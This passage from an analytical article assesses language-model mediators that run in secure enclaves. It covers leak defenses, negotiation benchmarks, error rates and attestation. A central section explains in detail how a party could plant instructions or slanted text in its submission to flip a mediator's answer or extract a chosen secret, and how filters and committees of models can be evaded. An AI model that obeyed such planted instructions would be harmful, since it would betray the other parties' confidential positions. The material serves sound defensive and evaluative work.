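3. If the monitor flags an answer, a rewriting step removes the secret and tries to keep the rest. Answers that pass the check go out unchanged.

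Ordinary safety training shows a model many hostile requests and teaches it to refuse them, but an attacker may find a request that nobody included. Latent adversarial training instead interferes with the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The training minimizes

E[max −log(1 − P(secret | x, q; h + δ))] + β E[KL(new model ‖ original model)],

where x is the private text, q is the query and h stands for the activations. The maximum is over all disturbances δ up to a fixed size. At each step, the procedure searches for the small disturbance that makes the model most likely to reveal the secret, then adjusts the model so that even this disturbance fails. If the model would reveal the secret with probability 0.9, the penalty is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.01 it is only 0.01. The second term measures how far the model's predictions have moved from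 the original ones, which discourages it from protecting secrets by refusing everything. Only about 2% of the parameters change.

The monitor adds 8.6 seconds to each answer, and a rewrite adds another 29.4 seconds. When all the parties share one answer, the system runs the check only once, however many parties there are.

### What the tests found

Duddu and He ran their system on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor in its confidential mode. They tried three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B) and used a fourth, Qwen3-8B, as both monitor and rewriter. The tasks were to answer questions about a private document, find the categories that several private collections share, and answer questions from a private database.

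The shared-categories task most resembles mediation because one model reads several parties' submissions and gives them all the same answer. Each party holds a set of short encyclopedia articles, each in one of 14 categories. If one party has articles on a brewery and a violinist, and another has articles on an airline and a river, the answer should be "company", with no mention of the brewery or the airline.

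Duddu and He measure accuracy with a score called set F1, which combines the fraction of listed categories that are correct with the fraction of correct categories that are listed. A perfect answer scores 1. If the sets share two categories and the model lists both plus a wrong one, the fractions are 2/3 and 1, and the score is 0.8. If it lists one of the two and nothing else, the score is 0.67.

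Leakage here is the share of answers that disclose a marked item. Adversarial queries are designed to trick the model, for instance by imitating a developer's debugging command or by including two dozen invented examples of a model revealing secrets. Indirect queries are requests to describe or spell out the secret.

| Shared-categories task | Ministral-8B | gemma-2-9b | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
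| Accuracy, no defenses | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy, all defenses | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Leakage, ordinary queries, no defenses | 7% | 6% | 21% |
| Leakage, ordinary queries, all defenses | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Leakage, adversarial queries, no defenses | 100% | 99% | 49% |
| Leakage, adversarial queries, retraining only | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Leakage, adversarial queries, all defenses | 2% | 4% | 3% |
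| Leakage, indirect queries, no defenses | 31% | 15% | 64% |
| Leakage, indirect queries, all defenses | 3% | 3% | 4% |

Without defenses, two of the three models leaked a secret almost every time someone tried to trick them, even inside an enclave. Retraining stopped most of these leaks but was less reliable against indirect queries. In the database task, retraining raised the share of gemma-2-9b's answers that repeated a secret word for word from 61% to 89%. The monitor and rewriter then cut that to 5%.

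The accuracy scores are low for a mediator. Sorting encyclopedia articles into 14 broad categories is surely easier than deciding whether a firm that rejects "the state" would accept a public university. The scoring is also generous, since it converts each category the model names to the nearest of the 14 labels. Most of the errors come from the models rather than the defenses, because two of the three models do about as well with the defenses as without them. Larger models would probably make fewer errors, but Duddu and He used small ones so that the model, monitor and rewriter would fit on one processor.

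The scores don't measure how often the models would get a yes-or-no question wrong. A model that finds one of two shared categories scores only 0.67, but it would correctly answer "yes" if asked whether the sets have anything in common. A model that names a category when the sets share none would answer wrongly.

### How far to trust the leakage figures

The fall in word-for-word leaks is convincing because a simple text search counts them, but the figures are much weaker evidence that a negotiating position would stay secret.

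One reason is that Duddu and He marked the secrets with Microsoft Presidio, an automatic detector that they set to look for names of people, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. If the detector misses a secret, the system doesn't protect it, and they don't count its disclosure as a leak. They acknowledge that their figures are therefore a lower bound. A seller's minimum price or a firm's willingness to accept a university tester fits none of these types. The parties could mark such passages by hand, but some secrets aren't in any particular passage, such as when B's whole submission suggests that its product is late.

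Duddu and He also left the hardest cases out of their tests by dropping questions whose correct answer was itself a marked secret, so that accuracy and secrecy never conflicted. In a negotiation they always conflict to some extent, because the correct answer depends on the parties' limits and reveals something about them.

Indirect leaks are harder to count than literal ones, so Duddu and He used a copy of Qwen3-8B to judge them. They chose it because it comes from a different developer than the three models being tested, but the monitor is also a copy of Qwen3-8B. If a paraphrase gets past the monitor because Qwen3-8B doesn't recognize it, the judge will probably miss it too.

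The results give some reason to doubt that the judge catches every paraphrased leak. In the shared-categories task, counting paraphrases as well as literal leaks doesn't change the leak rate for any model, type of query or stage of defense. In the document task, the judge did find paraphrased leaks. Counting them raises the rate for the undefended Ministral-8B under indirect queries from 54% to 64%. Perhaps the models never paraphrased a secret in the shared-categories task, but the judge may also have missed it when they did.

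The monitor misses some leaks. In a separate check on the shared-categories task, it caught 95% of Ministral-8B's leaks, 87% of gemma-2-9b's and 75% of OLMo-2-7B's (it missed 13 of 52).

### What a yes-or-no answer would prevent

If a filter releases only "yes" or "no", the model can't repeat, paraphrase, translate or spell out a secret, however it was trained and whatever the monitor recognizes. The parties could then do without retraining, monitoring and rewriting. They would save time, and a model such as gemma-2-9b would avoid the loss of accuracy that came with those defenses.

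The answer can still leak one bit of information that A shouldn't learn. Suppose A plants an instruction in its submission that makes the model answer "yes" only if B could wait at least six months. A then chooses which fact to learn, instead of learning whatever the deal function implies. The filter would let the answer through, and a monitor like Duddu and He's wouldn't catch it because the word "yes" contains no secret. The time the model takes could also leak information, so Duddu and He pad every answer to a fixed length.

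If the parties also ask the mediator to describe a suitable agreement in its own words, they reintroduce all the leaks of free text. They could instead restrict it to naming one of the 18 packages of tester and delay or answering "no". With 19 possible answers, each run could reveal at most log₂ 19 bits, or about 4.2.

### Auditors that answer a few set questions

Other researchers have designed similar systems for audits, where one party wants to check something about another's private data. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a model that inspects a company's files and answers an outsider's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The outsider never sees the files or the model's reasons.

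Each answer is one of four options and reveals at most two bits, so a cap of 40 questions keeps the total leak to at most 80 bits. Rowstron points out that this is far too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key. But the same cap would not protect a party's negotiating limit, which is a much smaller secret. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find a whole-dollar limit between $1 and $100.

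Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. A second model broke each broad question into simpler ones for the auditor, and a full audit took 20 to 85 minutes. Two of the five broad questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. With the right paper, 37 of the 42 answers to these two questions were "yes", and Rowstron judged the other five to be fair criticisms. All 42 answers were "no" when the code was paired with a different paper chosen at random.

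This is encouraging, but unrelated papers are easy to tell apart. The difficult cases for a mediator are positions that almost match. The best evidence on these cases is an anecdote. When Rowstron audited an early draft of the paper itself, the system detected that the code lacked the question limits the draft described.

The other three questions were more subjective. They asked whether the code seemed complete and tested, whether its quality was closer to a prototype or a finished product, and whether its cryptography was correct. None mentioned the paper, so swapping the paper shouldn't have affected the answers, yet 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron says less than 20% changed, which is right only as a share of all 105 answers, and that the changed answers seemed to be borderline cases. If a mediator were this unstable on borderline positions, whether the parties got a deal would depend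 partly on luck.

The experiment tested only the model's judgment. Rowstron's computer had no enclave, so he simulated one, and the auditor sent what it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview on Google's servers. He expects providers to eventually run their most capable models in enclaves too.

Rowstron's system also leaves the company with an encrypted record of what the auditor read and how it reached each answer, in case of a later dispute. A mediator would have more trouble keeping such a record, because the record would contain every party's position. The parties could encrypt it so that opening it required every party's key, but then a party that benefited from a mistake could withhold its key.

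### Scoring grant applications

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to public funding. A model in an enclave scores grant applications, and a human panel makes the final decision. The enclave signs a record that links the original application, the cleaned-up text that the model received, the model and scoring rules, and the result. If an applicant appeals, an independent body can use this record to check that the agency used the approved model and didn't alter the application. The paper presents a design but no prototype or measurements.

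The design keeps the model and scoring rules secret, because applicants who knew them could tailor their proposals to the model instead of proposing better research. A negotiator would have a similar temptation. If B has a copy of the mediator's model, it can privately test many versions of its submission and send the one that works best. But if the parties can't examine the model, they have to trust whoever approved it. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved models, since an agency that kept its own list would have a conflict of interest.

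### Testing a model in an enclave

Some systems use an enclave to test the model itself. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside an enclave and publishing signed results, so that outsiders can check that the developer tested the model it claims to have tested. A prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves gave the expected results, but cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as running it on graphics processors. Parties to a negotiation could use the same method to test a mediator on practice cases before trusting it with real ones.

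### Signed plans and appeals

The auditor in a box answers agreed questions about private data, and both sides are responsible for the questions. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes such a protocol for AI companies that monitor their users' chats. The company might look for attempts to build a weapon, but a user can't tell whether it also looks for political opinions. The company and the user therefore both sign a plan that specifies what an open model in an enclave may look for. The enclave never evaluates questions outside the plan, and any change to the plan needs both signatures. Firms negotiating a delay could likewise sign a plan that specifies the deal function and the number of permitted runs.

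A prototype of the auditor in a box runs example plans from start to finish in a real enclave. This shows that the parts work together, but not how often the model is wrong. The design lets a party appeal errors. A company wrongly accused of breaking a rule knows it is innocent and can submit evidence that explains the misunderstanding. A public log records failed appeals, so others can see if a party keeps trying different explanations until one works.

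Appeals would help a mediator less. A company knows when an accusation is false, but parties who hear "no" can't tell whether they have missed a deal, because none of them knows what the others would have accepted. They could appeal every "no" as a precaution, but each appeal would run the mediator again and reveal more about their limits.

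## Wrong answers and manipulated answers

Appeals would correct few of a mediator's mistakes, so the parties need to know beforehand roughly how often it is wrong. It can make mistakes even when everyone is honest, because comparing several long documents is difficult. A party can also deliberately write its submission so that the mediator makes a mistake.

### How a mediator misreads honest parties

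In the original three-firm example, the right answer is "yes", with a university tester and a delay of up to two months. Small changes to the submissions show what can go wrong.

The model may invent a condition. Suppose A complains for a page about how slowly university laboratories work, but never refuses to use one. If the model treats the complaint as a refusal, it will find no tester that suits all three firms and answer "no".

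The model may also overlook an exception. Suppose the firms are discussing a delay that starts in October, but an annex to C's submission rules out any delay in the last quarter of the year, when C makes most of its sales. A model that misses the annex would report that a deal exists when none does.

The model can also make ordinary arithmetic errors. If the laboratory needs nine weeks and C will wait 60 days, C's limit is three days too short, but a model that rounds both figures to two months wrongly answers "yes".

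The order of the submissions in the prompt can change the model's answer, though it shouldn't. Three submissions can be arranged in six ways. A model may class a public university as part of the state if it has just processed B's attack on state inspectors, but may not if C's praise of the university's independence comes first. People who use models to judge competing answers often run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, because the verdict sometimes changes.

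Writing style can have a similar effect. B's lawyers write "under no circumstances", while C writes "we would rather not" and means it just as firmly. If the only available tester is a private company, C's refusal to accept one rules out a deal, but the model may treat it as a preference and answer "yes".

A model that regularly reads polite refusals as weaker than they are is biased against polite parties. This bias is less obvious than giving one party a better price, which a mediator that answers only "yes" or "no" can't do. The mediator would keep answering "yes" to deals that C had politely ruled out, and C's rivals would enter open talks expecting C to give way.

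The three firms state seven conditions between them. If the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all seven right only 87% of the time. Some errors are harmless. For example, if the model misreads A's three months as four, C's two months is still the shortest limit.

### Models that bargain for one side

Most experiments have had the model represent one party, so they test only some of the skills a neutral mediator needs. In an early example, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over a price, and reported that the copies traded about 92% of the time. In the first versions, agents sometimes treated their own limit as a target they could compromise on. The researchers mostly fixed this by repeating in the instructions that the limit was absolute.

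Newer models rarely need the reminder. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, put 13 models through 1,800 price negotiations each, against a simulated opponent whose limit and habits the researchers had set. In a third of the negotiations the two limits didn't overlap, so the right result was no deal. These are the figures for five of the models:

| Model | Deals reached when one existed | Deals reached when none existed | Negotiations with a serious rule breach |
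|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.17% | 2.06% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, missed almost half of the available deals. Qwen3.6-Plus made the only false deal in the experiment, one in 600 negotiations. But the test made false deals unlikely, because each model received its own limit as an exact number, while a mediator has to work out limits from prose. The simulated opponent also never accepted terms beyond its own limit, so a false deal could occur only if the model exceeded its own limit.

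The opponent's tone affected the models more than it should have. Zhang and colleagues compared opponents that all set prices in the same way, but only some hinted at their bargaining stance in their messages. The hints were useful, yet all 13 models captured 1 to 6 percentage points less of the available gain when they received them. The researchers argue that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining brittle. A mediator that receives one warm submission and one hostile one might make the same mistake.

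Bargaining over a price involves only one issue, but Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, ran an experiment closer to the three firms' problem. Copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups that had to choose among four plans. One representative asked for a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. If any of them voted no, every group got a fallback. Two of the four plans were better than the fallback for everyone. The proposer could see all the payoffs and was reminded that it needed all three votes.

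Only 6 of 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone. A proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan half the time. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups, and the second group asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer, acting for the first group, offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second group voted down because it was worth less to them than the fallback. A fourth plan, worth 57, 47 and 50, would have given the proposer's group more than the requested plan and still left everyone better off than the fallback.

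When the display also showed how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of good deals rose from 6 to 31. The proposer could have worked out these counts itself with a few subtractions. Some of its failures may have come from overambitious offers rather than miscounting, and a neutral mediator would have no group to favor. But GPT-4.1 had similar trouble in an earlier experiment by Ali, in which only one of eight plans benefited everyone. When a deal needed unanimous consent, the proposers put that plan to a final vote in 2 of 24 cases.

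The Qwen voters made no such mistakes. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. This suggests that ratification can stop false deals, though it couldn't recover good plans that nobody had put to a vote.

Models can also fail to agree on a deal that someone has already proposed. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) reports 500 runs of a six-party negotiation for each method it tested. With the basic model, someone proposed a valid deal in 97% of runs, but all six parties agreed in only 37%. The paper's method, which estimates what every other party wants, raised the agreement rate to 62%. A neutral mediator has an advantage here because the parties tell it what they want.

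It also avoids losing value to long negotiations. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds on average. After accounting for the delay, they kept only 66.2% of the possible value, compared with 96.4% for an ideal bargainer.

None of these percentages would carry over unchanged to a mediator. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that models did better with a structured protocol than in free-form talks, and it warns that results can depend on the model and the set-up.

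### Models that mediate

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested a model as a mediator in 164 disputes over a basketball jersey between a human seller and a buyer played by GPT-4o. GPT-5 mediated some of the disputes, an untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology.

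The talks collapsed in 47.3% of disputes with the model, 58.0% with a human mediator and 54.2% with none. These differences could easily be due to chance, since reliably detecting a true gap of ten points would take nearly 400 disputes per group. The model suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Weak evidence suggested that the parties it helped found better bargains when they had more to trade. A mediator in open talks also has to calm people down and persuade them, so a collapse doesn't show that the model misjudged whether a deal was possible.

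A mediator may interpret a submission perfectly and still be wrong about what the party will accept a week later, because priorities can change during a dispute. In the experiment, Hale and Gratch asked participants to rank their priorities before and after the dispute, and the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.58.

An assistant that helps a party prepare might also change that party's position. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared a system built on GPT-4o with professional mediators in a study of 38 students. The system and the professionals each talked privately with one party to an imaginary dispute between roommates. The system estimated what the students wanted more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals. But 36.6% of its messages contained affirming remarks, about twice the professionals'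 rate.

After talking to the model, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, by 0.20 on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a person rated them 0.36 lower. The samples are small, but if B drafted its submission with such an assistant, a mild dislike of government testers might turn into a refusal. Bergen and Kraus later cut the share of affirming messages to 16.8% by changing the instructions.

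Tests like these measure how well a mediator helps people talk. *ProMediate* (2025), which covers negotiations among several parties, scores a model on how far it moves the group toward consensus and how fast it responds. A mediator that only answers "yes" or "no" would be better tested on a large set of submissions with known correct answers.

### When deals are rare

Even a low error rate can make the mediator's "yes, a deal is possible" unreliable. Suppose a deal is possible in 10% of negotiations and the mediator is right 95% of the time, whether or not one is possible. In 1,000 negotiations, 100 have a possible deal, and the mediator answers "yes" in 95 of them. It also wrongly answers "yes" in 45 of the other 900. So 45 of its 140 "yes" answers, or about 32%, are wrong.

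In general, if a deal exists with probability p and the mediator errs with probability e either way, the share of "yes" answers that are false is

(1 − p)e / ((1 − p)e + p(1 − e)).

With e fixed at 5%, the result depends heavily on p:

| Negotiations in which a deal exists | "Yes" answers that are false deals | "No" answers that are missed deals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
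| 90% | 0.6% | 32% |

Rivals who have never cooperated are probably nearer the top row, while a buyer and seller who have already agreed on most terms are probably nearer the bottom. The parties seldom know which row applies to them, because secrecy keeps them from learning how often deals exist.

Suppose parties in the top row want no more than 5% of "yes" answers to be false. The mediator can then wrongly answer "yes" in at most about 0.56% of the cases without a deal. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to answer about 540 such practice cases without error, and they would have to be as difficult as the real ones.

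### Which mistake costs more

A false deal wastes time and money on talks that can't succeed, and a missed deal loses the value of the agreement. If a false deal costs the three firms $50,000 and a missed deal costs them $950,000, the mediator should answer "yes" even on quite weak evidence. When the mediator puts the chance of a deal at p, a "yes" costs (1 − p) × $50,000 on average and a "no" costs p × $950,000, so "yes" costs less whenever p is above 5%.

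But legal fees may be the smallest part of the cost of a false deal. Once the firms start to talk openly, B has to explain why it objects to a ministry-funded laboratory, which gives its rivals information they can use. If B also postpones its launch because it expects an agreement, it loses sales. If the total reaches $950,000, the two mistakes cost the same, and the mediator should answer "yes" only when a deal is more likely than not.

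The parties could put such a threshold in the prompt, but it would help only if the model's estimates of p were reliable. The results of Zhang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that. When they asked the models to estimate the opponent's limit, urgency and stance during the bargaining, the strongest models' errors stayed flat or grew over ten rounds.

### Why nobody notices

Developers usually learn about mistakes from their users, but the developers of a confidential mediator get little of this feedback. After a false "yes", the open talks fail, but talks also fail after a correct "yes" when each side holds out for more, so A would probably blame B's stubbornness rather than the model. When the model misses a possible deal, the parties never begin open talks, so they have no failure to report.

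To find the error, the firms would have to compare their submissions, which they used the mediator to avoid. The enclave has also erased its copies. Bias is even harder to detect because it shows up only across many sessions. A firm that keeps getting "yes" for deals it has ruled out can't know whether other firms get the same result.

A human mediator who was unsure about B's letter would phone and ask whether "the state" included public universities. If the model could do the same, it would make fewer mistakes, but B would learn from the question that a public university was probably under discussion. The parties could avoid this by having the model ask everyone the same long list of questions, but that would bring back some of the work of writing a form.

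### Instructions hidden in a submission

A party that wants a particular answer, whether or not it is correct, can try prompt injection, which means including text in its submission that the model treats as an instruction instead of data. This is possible because a language model receives the agreed prompt and all the submissions as one sequence of text, with no firm boundary between them. The enclave doesn't prevent this, since it runs the agreed program on whatever text the parties send.

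The developers of the leading models now publish test results. The security firm Gray Swan collects attacks in which a document or web page contains malicious text meant to redirect a model working for someone else. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The first column comes from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The second comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

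| Model | Schneier on Security | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has a different score in each column, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Single attempts succeed far less often, at 0.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's own automated tests show a similar improvement between its two models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol through outside content. The rate for GPT-6 Astra is 0.21%.

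Attack success rates also vary widely with the task. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding task, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but also that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

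These figures probably understate the risk to a mediator. In Gray Swan's tests, the attacker has to make the model do something plainly harmful, such as steal data or send money. An attacker in a negotiation only has to change a "no" to a "yes", and the mediator is allowed to give either answer.

The parties may also have to use a weaker model, because they need one whose weights they can obtain. That rules out the models in the table unless their developers agree to share the weights. *LongPIBench* (2026), which hides attacks in long documents, found much higher attack success rates in tests that included small open models. In one test involving reviews of papers, all six kinds of simple attack succeeded every time. Without an attack, the model gave the result the attacker wanted 3% of the time.

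Sharing the weights also lets A rehearse its attack on a private copy of the mediator, and limiting the number of real sessions does little to prevent this. But A has to rehearse with invented submissions from B and C, so wording that works in rehearsal may fail in the real session.

### Attacks on model judges

A closer comparison is a model that grades or ranks texts, since the writers have a stake in the result. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge, and the success rates they have measured for attacks on it vary widely.

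In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), the strongest attack changed the verdict in 42.9% to 73.8% of cases, depending on the model, and a simple one changed it in 29.8% to 66.7%. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which date from 2023 and 2024, did better than the open models by 25 to 30 percentage points. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) reports success rates of only about 5% for a simple attack and 22.8% to 24.1% for a more elaborate one, but it counts an attack as successful only if the judge switches to the answer the attacker chose. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), cites one study with success rates of 89% to 99%.

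The range is too wide for a single estimate for a mediator. Most of these judges are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would surely do better. But even the lowest figure is high for a negotiation between rivals. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time and deals are rare, it can produce as many false deals as ordinary errors do in the base-rate example.

### Slanted submissions

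A party can also influence the model without giving it any instruction, by slanting its submission to change how the model interprets another party's position. Suppose A includes a confident passage about how independent public universities are from government. If the model relies on that passage to interpret B's refusal of "the state", it may report a deal that B would reject. This differs from ordinary misreporting, in which a party lies about its own position and an ideal mediator takes the lie at face value. A hasn't lied about what it would accept, and it may believe what it wrote.

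*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models used as judges, between attacks that give the model a command and attacks that influence it through slanted content. Filters can recognize a command by its wording but have no such marker for slanted content. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes short phrases that raise a text's score regardless of its quality, which suggests that a passage can sway a model without being a good argument.

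No clear line separates slanting from ordinary advocacy. Parties to a negotiation are supposed to explain their interests persuasively, and a rule against doing so would remove much of the reason for using a language model. The parties could agree that each will describe only its own position, but the model would have to enforce that rule because no one else reads the submissions.

### Choosing what the answer reveals

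Manipulation can also make the permitted answer reveal a fact of A's choosing. If a pact needs the consent of both B and C, an honest answer gives A about 0.31 bits of information about B's decision. An instruction that makes the answer depend only on B's decision gives A the full bit.

A can also ask about things unrelated to the deal. For example, B's submission may mention that its product has failed a safety test, as a reason for wanting more time. Honest submissions from A could never reveal this, even over repeated sessions, because the deal function uses only the terms B would accept. But if A controls the answer, A can make "yes" mean that B's product has failed a test.

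A loses little by doing this if it never wanted a deal. It may have already decided to launch on time and joined the session only to learn about its rivals. B and C receive the same answer and believe it. A false "yes" leads them into pointless talks, where they may reveal still more, and a false "no" ends a negotiation that could have succeeded.

A learns much less from the answer if the instruction often fails. Suppose A thinks B's product is equally likely to have passed or failed, and the honest answer would look like a coin toss to A. If the instruction works with probability q, the answer matches the fact with probability (1 + q)/2. A learns one bit when q is 100%, 0.19 bits when it is 50%, and only about 0.005 bits when it is 8.5%. A modest improvement in the model's resistance therefore protects secrets well, unless A's rehearsals have found a wording that works far more often than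 average.

### Defenses and their limits

Training seems to be the most effective defense so far. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker and credits this for the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But an 8.5% chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts is still a serious risk for a party whose position is valuable. The parties also can't apply OpenAI's training to an open model unless they have similar resources.

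Developers also add safeguards around the model, such as filters that look for attacks. For Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding task, these cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. They helped less against repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, where the success rate after 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%. Filters may also raise more false alarms in a negotiation than in other uses, because legal documents are full of commands. "The parties shall treat any public body as part of the state" is a legitimate condition, but a filter could flag it as an instruction to the model.

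*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that attacks placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, were considerably more effective than attacks in the text it was judging. If the parties agree on the prompt in advance and the enclave's measurement covers it, no party can change it unnoticed, so an attacker can only place an attack in its own submission.

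A committee of different models can catch some of the slanted submissions that filters miss, because a sudden disagreement among them is suspicious. If a text fools each of three models 10% of the time, independently, it fools at least two of them only 2.8% of the time. Real models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes, so the benefit is smaller in practice. An attacker with copies of all three models can also test a text on them before submitting it.

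Running the model on all six orders of the submissions would expose answers that depend on the order. If the runs disagree, the parties have to choose between "no" and a separate "unsure", the same awkward choice they face when a session ends without an answer.

Punishment might deter manipulation better than filters do, but it requires evidence, and the enclave deletes each submission within minutes. A lawyer who hid an instruction in a court filing, by contrast, would risk discovery for years. The program could identify the party whose text triggered a filter, but an innocent party would then need to show the others its confidential submission to clear itself.

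## What attestation proves and where the hardware fails

A party that hides an instruction in its submission can learn at most one bit per session from a yes-or-no answer. Someone who breaks the enclave can read every submission and choose the answer. The parties rely on attestation to rule this out, but in 2025 researchers forged attestations with about $1,000 of equipment.

### The chain of evidence

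Duddu and He's system produces a series of signed statements that build on one another. If a mediator worked the same way, firm B could check it as follows.

1. B starts with the public keys of Intel and Nvidia, which certify the keys inside the chips they make. B has to take these on trust.

2. The processor and the graphics processor each sign a report showing that they are genuine and that their protection is switched on. B needs both reports, because the submissions pass through the processor on their way to the model.

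3. The processor's report contains a hash of the software in the enclave, which B compares with the hash of the software the parties agreed on. This software does all the later measuring, so a flaw in it would undermine every step that follows.

4. The software hashes the model's weights, including any parameters added in retraining.

5. It hashes each party's submission. It uses the copy in protected memory, so the host can't swap the text between the check and the run.

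6. After the run, it signs the result:

σ = Sign(Hash(prompt, input attestations, model attestation, answer), nonce).

B knows the prompt, the model, its own submission and the answer, so it can recompute those hashes. If the host had changed one word of B's submission, the hash of that submission would not match. B can't check A's hash against what A wrote, but A can. By comparing hashes afterwards, the three firms can confirm that their answers came from the same run. Duddu and He also sign the monitor's verdict, and a mediator could sign its filter's decision the same way.

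The hashes can reveal private inputs that are short or predictable, although Duddu and He state that they reveal nothing about the inputs. If the buyer submits a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, a seller who sees the hash can hash all 100 numbers and find the match. Each party can prevent this by adding a long random string to its submission before the software hashes it. Duddu and He mention this remedy for only one part of their system, but a mediator would need it throughout.

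### What the checks cost

Hashing the weights is the slowest step. It took 58 to 65 seconds for Duddu and He's three models, but the system does it only once, at startup. If the time grows in proportion to model size, hashing a model with 70 billion parameters would take about nine minutes.

The other checks lengthened each run of the shared-categories task, with two to six parties, by only 0.05% to 0.18%. One reason is that the hardware signs once for everyone. With four parties, the software hashes A's record together with B's, and C's with D's, then hashes the two results together, and the hardware signs only this last hash. C receives D's hash and the combined hash for A and B, so it can recompute the signed value without seeing anyone else's data. The added time per party fell from about 10 milliseconds with two parties to about 6 with six.

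Biderman and colleagues measured a delay of two to six seconds at the start of each chat, while the user's computer checked the processor and graphics processor. They also found that the enclave slows small models more than large ones, because the two chips have to encrypt everything they exchange. At loads typical of online chat, a model with 3 billion parameters ran about 28.5% slower, one with 8 billion about 4.6% slower, and those above 10 billion less than 1% slower, so speed is no reason for the parties to choose a small model.

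### What a valid chain shows

If every check passes, B knows that a particular model produced this answer from a particular prompt and particular inputs, but not whether the answer is right. Bicakci concedes the same limit for grant decisions.

Attestation also doesn't show that the software is harmless. A mediator that secretly forwarded every submission to A would still produce a valid attestation. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) says that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". To learn what the software does, B has to read its source code and check that the hash matches that source.

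Matching the hash in an attestation to source code is difficult because the hash is of the compiled program, and compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files. The compiler may record the time, for instance, which changes the hash. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source with the same tools gets an identical file. B can then read the code, compile it and compare the resulting hash with the one in the attestation.

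Xie and colleagues built a system around this procedure. It relays messages between users and the companies that run language models, and the part that handles readable text is only 851 lines of code. To test whether users could audit it, they planted ten security flaws and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other all ten.

A mediator's software is much larger. Duddu and He's enclave contains the Ubuntu operating system and PyTorch, a standard library for running models, which together have millions of lines of code. The parties would have to rely on the many other people who use and inspect these programs, but they could still read the few hundred lines specific to the mediator, such as the code that assembles the prompt and filters the answer.

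Rented machines add software that the parties may be unable to inspect. Biderman and colleagues ran their prototype on Microsoft's Azure, whose virtual machines used closed-source code, and they concede that users of the demonstration had to trust Microsoft. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses enclaves, reports that Google publishes and signs the program that starts its enclaves but does not release its source code. Customers can therefore check that they have the program Google intended, but not what it does.

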